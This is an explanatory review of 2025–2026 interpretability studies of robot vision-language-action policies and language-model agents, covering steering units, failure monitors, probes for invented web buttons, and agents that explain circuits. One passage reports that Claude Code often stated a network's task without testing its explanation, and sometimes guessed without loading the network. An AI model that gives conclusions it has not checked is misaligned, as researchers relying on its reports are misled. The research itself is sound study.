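A vision-language-action model is a much larger kind of robot policy. Researchers start with a model trained on pictures and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot movements. It takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the robot's next action. Because the model has already learned from human language, it might contain human concepts before it controls a robot.

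Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, labelled units in these models using the models' own vocabulary. Many units each add their own fixed list of numbers to the activations, in proportion to how active the unit is. The researchers calculated which words each list makes more likely. In the picture-and-text model behind one robot policy, for example, one unit made "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" more likely. The share of units with a recognisable theme was about the same before and after robot training, even though the model had to produce only actions during that training.

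To test whether these units affect movement, Häon and colleagues fixed groups of 10 or 20 of them at a high value. In simulation, they used OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model, on ten household tasks. Activating "fast" units made the arm move 27.7% further on average than activating "slow" ones. The effect varied widely between settings, and in at least one it was close to zero and apparently in the wrong direction.

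Häon and colleagues also tried a three-billion-parameter model on a real robot arm. They first trained it on recordings of the arm carrying toys at various heights and speeds, without labels for either. Activating "low" units then produced the lowest movements, and activating "slow" units produced the slowest. Activating "high" and "fast" units had little effect. The researchers suggest that the model may already have represented its normal movements as high and fast, but this is a guess. Activating randomly chosen units also had little effect, so the "low" and "slow" labels seem to be meaningful.

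The speed result shows only that the altered models proposed slower movements, not that the arm could complete the task slowly. To compare all the versions from the same positions, the researchers had the robot carry out only the normal model's actions and calculated what the altered models would have done. They also warn that a group of units can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a unit's meaning can change between models and tasks.

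### Explaining why a robot failed

When a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, someone watching can't tell whether the policy got the bowl's position wrong or mistimed the grasp. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tried to tell such cases apart using sparse autoencoders. They studied three vision-language-action models, including OpenVLA and the newer π0.5.

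Earlier in 2026, Swann and colleagues had found that most sparse features in such models were memorised, meaning that they were active only in a few scenes. On OpenVLA, fewer than one in 200 were general. Ahmed and colleagues blame the method, which averaged the activations for all parts of the image and instruction before looking for features. They kept these parts separate and used a fixed rule to name the features:

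1. Write a list of concepts in advance. Some describe the present state, such as "bowl grasped", and others the next action, such as "gripper closing next".
2. Keep a name only if the concept holds nearly every time the feature is active, and if the feature also picks out enough of the cases where the concept holds.
3. Check the name again on new starting positions and, for OpenVLA, on a task that played no part in choosing it.

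On OpenVLA, some names for states and some for actions passed. None did when the researchers applied the same rule to single units, random directions or an untrained copy of the model. Names that pass the rule are much less likely to be wrong than names based on a few striking examples, but the rule can't find a concept that isn't on the list.

The researchers then held features at a high value while the simulated robot moved. For 12 of 14 movement concepts on OpenVLA, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. On π0.5, the arm moved along the expected axis but in the opposite direction. Raising the feature for moving in the positive x direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while raising random features gave a share of 48%.

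Ahmed and colleagues say the name isn't wrong, because every direction in π0.5 that predicts the movement has the same reversed effect. This suggests that the reversal is a general property of the model, but an engineer who relied on the name would still have pushed the arm the wrong way. Nobody has explained why a feature that predicts the movement has the reverse effect on it.

Monitors that used the named features detected failures very well in some tests. On π0.5 in simulation, one caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A monitor that used all the activations caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. On a physical robot, however, the main monitors' results were statistically compatible with guessing. The operator had stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little of each failure to detect.

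Explaining the failures was much harder. A language model turned the record of active features into a short note, and the researchers checked whether the type of failure given in the note matched what had happened in the simulator. It matched for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and about a third of π0.5 failures. On the physical robot's stove task, the note was right for three of the eight failures they could score. The language model usually described the record correctly, so Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the list of concepts, which didn't separate some stages of a task.

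Gaps in the autoencoder could cause the same trouble. The note treats an inactive feature as a sign that the policy didn't represent something, such as the gripper being near the bowl. But a linear probe could read every concept on the list from the physical robot's policy, so an inactive feature may mean only that the autoencoder missed the information.

### When a language model invents a button

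A language model becomes a policy when a program carries out the actions it writes and shows it the results. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied one mistake that such agents make on live websites, which is choosing an action the page doesn't offer. At each step, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion parameters, a list of the available actions. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% weren't on the list. When asked to find a used Tesla, for example, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't there, although it could have clicked "Shop".

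A linear probe could partly predict these errors before the model had written a word. Given a random error and a random valid action, it rated the error as more suspicious 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of errors but turned 7% of valid actions into errors. At those rates, the overall share of errors would fall from about 33% to 10%. However, an action counts as corrected if it exists on the page, even though it might still be a poor choice for the task.

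The direction also depended on how the list was formatted. When Aghzal and colleagues presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a data format, the probe became much less accurate and the shift lost much of its effect. The direction must therefore have been at least partly about the format, and not only about a button not existing.

Other standard methods revealed less:

- **Changing components.** The best combination of changes to the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers fixed only 8.9% of errors. When the researchers amplified one layer tenfold, the model produced strings of nonsense, quite unlike its natural mistakes, which usually name a plausible button.
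- **Finding the relevant input.** Activation patching showed that the list of actions mattered, but not what it was about a particular list that led to an error. In half of the valid steps, the model could also copy its choice from its own earlier actions.
- **Comparing matched situations.** Removing the action that the model had correctly chosen led to an invented one only 38% of the time. The two runs then went to different pages, so the researchers could no longer compare them step by step.
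- **Sparse autoencoders.** The features that differed most between errors and valid actions mostly favoured unrelated words. The autoencoder had learned from ordinary text, which may contain little that resembles browsing a website.

These methods did not explain why the agent invents a button on one page and not on another. Aghzal and colleagues could detect and redirect the decision, but they say they couldn't explain how the model makes it. The invented buttons gave the most understandable explanation. Many had names like "Search" or "Find", so the model seems to choose a sensible plan and then assume that the page supports it.

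The failure suggests that these methods need conditions a live website may not provide. In the maze studies, a researcher could move the cheese without changing anything else, and the same channels did the same job in every maze. On a live website, one change can affect the whole visit, and the agent may get the same information from different places at different steps. But this is only one mistake by one fairly small model, and an autoencoder trained on web browsing might have found more.

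### Deeper layers in longer tasks

Some studies of language-model agents measure their computation without identifying concepts in it. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, studied models from three families as they worked through several turns of research, programming or table-reading tasks. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer mostly affected nearby layers in the first turn, but by the fourth the effects spread through nearly the whole network.

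Cui and Luo conclude that the models use more of their depth as planning becomes more complex. They found the same pattern on separate sets of tasks, and when one model processed text that another had written. But the input also gets longer with every turn, and their measure takes the largest change at any position in the text. A longer text has more positions, so the largest change would tend to rise even if the model processed each position the same way. Adding irrelevant text to the first turn until it was as long as the fourth would help separate the effect of length from the effect of planning.

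Cui and Luo also estimated when the models' internal state settles. In the Qwen models, the direction of the activations stopped reversing about 40% of the way through the layers, while the likely next words became stable only after more than 90%. They interpret this as the models forming the general meaning early and refining the output later. That may be right, but the measurements don't show what the early layers have formed.

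### Can language models do the labelling?

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected 96 Sokoban channels by hand, but nobody could inspect a model with billions of parameters that way. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents could take over some of the work. They used 84 small networks that do tasks such as counting and sorting. A compiler had built each network from a short program, so the researchers knew what its parts were for. Further training then made the weights look more like those of an ordinary network.

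The researchers gave the agent a network's important components, 163 in all, and examples of its inputs and outputs. For each component, the agent recorded activations, proposed a role, and wrote code to test the idea by changing the component. If the test failed, the agent could try another idea, up to three in total. At the end, it assigned each component one of five general roles, described its specific job, and stated what the whole network did.

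| Model running the agent | Correct general role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always guessing the most common role would have been right 44% of the time, so the scores for general roles are less impressive than they look. The descriptions, which are closer to what a person would want to know, were often incomplete or wrong.

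Two language models graded the descriptions and task statements against the known answers, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. Two people also graded a sample of 17 components from each of the four agents, and their grades agreed well with the models' grades. This grading was possible only because the answers were already known. For an ordinary network, the agent's own experiments have to serve as the check, and experiments were what it did worst.

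In one network that detects spam words, for example, an agent proposed that a component combined information from earlier words. The agent's planned experiment would have shown whether the component mattered, but not whether it combined anything. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more reliable code but planned weaker tests. Newer models may well make fewer coding mistakes, but that alone would not fix a badly designed experiment.

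An agent can also identify a network's task correctly without testing its explanation. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without prescribing the steps. It identified the task as often as their own agent did on the same model. But it changed a component to test its explanation in only 15 cases, and in four it guessed from the examples without loading the network.

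The researchers also tried their agent on a part of Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model with eight billion parameters. This part adds three numbers. Three people judged the agent's descriptions of ten components. When the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight descriptions were correct and two were partly correct. When it used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been best at identifying tasks in the small networks, only one was correct and seven were wrong. Gemini often described a component as causing the answer just because its activations were related to the answer, a mistake people can also make with a probe.

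An agent like this could save researchers a lot of time if they can see which experiments it ran and which failed. But Khan and colleagues gave the agent the relevant components, which other researchers had already located in Llama's case. For the invented buttons, Aghzal and colleagues couldn't find a small set of components to give it.
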